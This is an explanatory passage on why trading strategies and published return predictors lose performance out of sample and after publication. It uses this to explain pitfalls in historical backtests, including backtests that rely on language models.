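Strategies that trade many assets on many signals lose more of their Sharpe ratio on new data. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, simulated trading in commodity futures and found that a strategy fitted to ten years of data kept only about 30 percent of its Sharpe ratio on new data. They mention that practitioners often just assume the ratio will fall by half.

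In real markets, the profits from a pattern also decline because other people learn about it. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this decline in 2016 for 97 variables that academic papers had reported as predictors of individual stock returns. Portfolios built on these variables earned 26 percent less in the years after the original data ended but before publication, and 58 percent less after publication. A portfolio that earned 1 percent a month in the original study would on average have earned 0.74 percent and then 0.42 percent, before costs.

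The first decline is a rough upper limit on how much of the original return was luck, because traders who found the pattern before publication may have caused part of the decline. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further decline of 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research.

A historical test of a published signal should report the years before and after publication separately. Suppose a model trained in 2026 uses a variable that researchers published in 2010, and the test covers 1995 to 2025. Walk-forward fitting keeps later prices out of the training data, but the modeler chose the variable because it had worked in the first half of the test period. Few investors knew about the variable then, so its returns in those years are also weak evidence of what it can earn now.

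Language models raise the same problem even without a published signal. A test using a model trained only on text up to 2015 can show that headlines from 2016 contained information about the next day's returns. But hardly anyone could use such a model in 2016, so the market had not adjusted to it. The simulated profit depends on one trader in 2016 having a tool that many traders have now.
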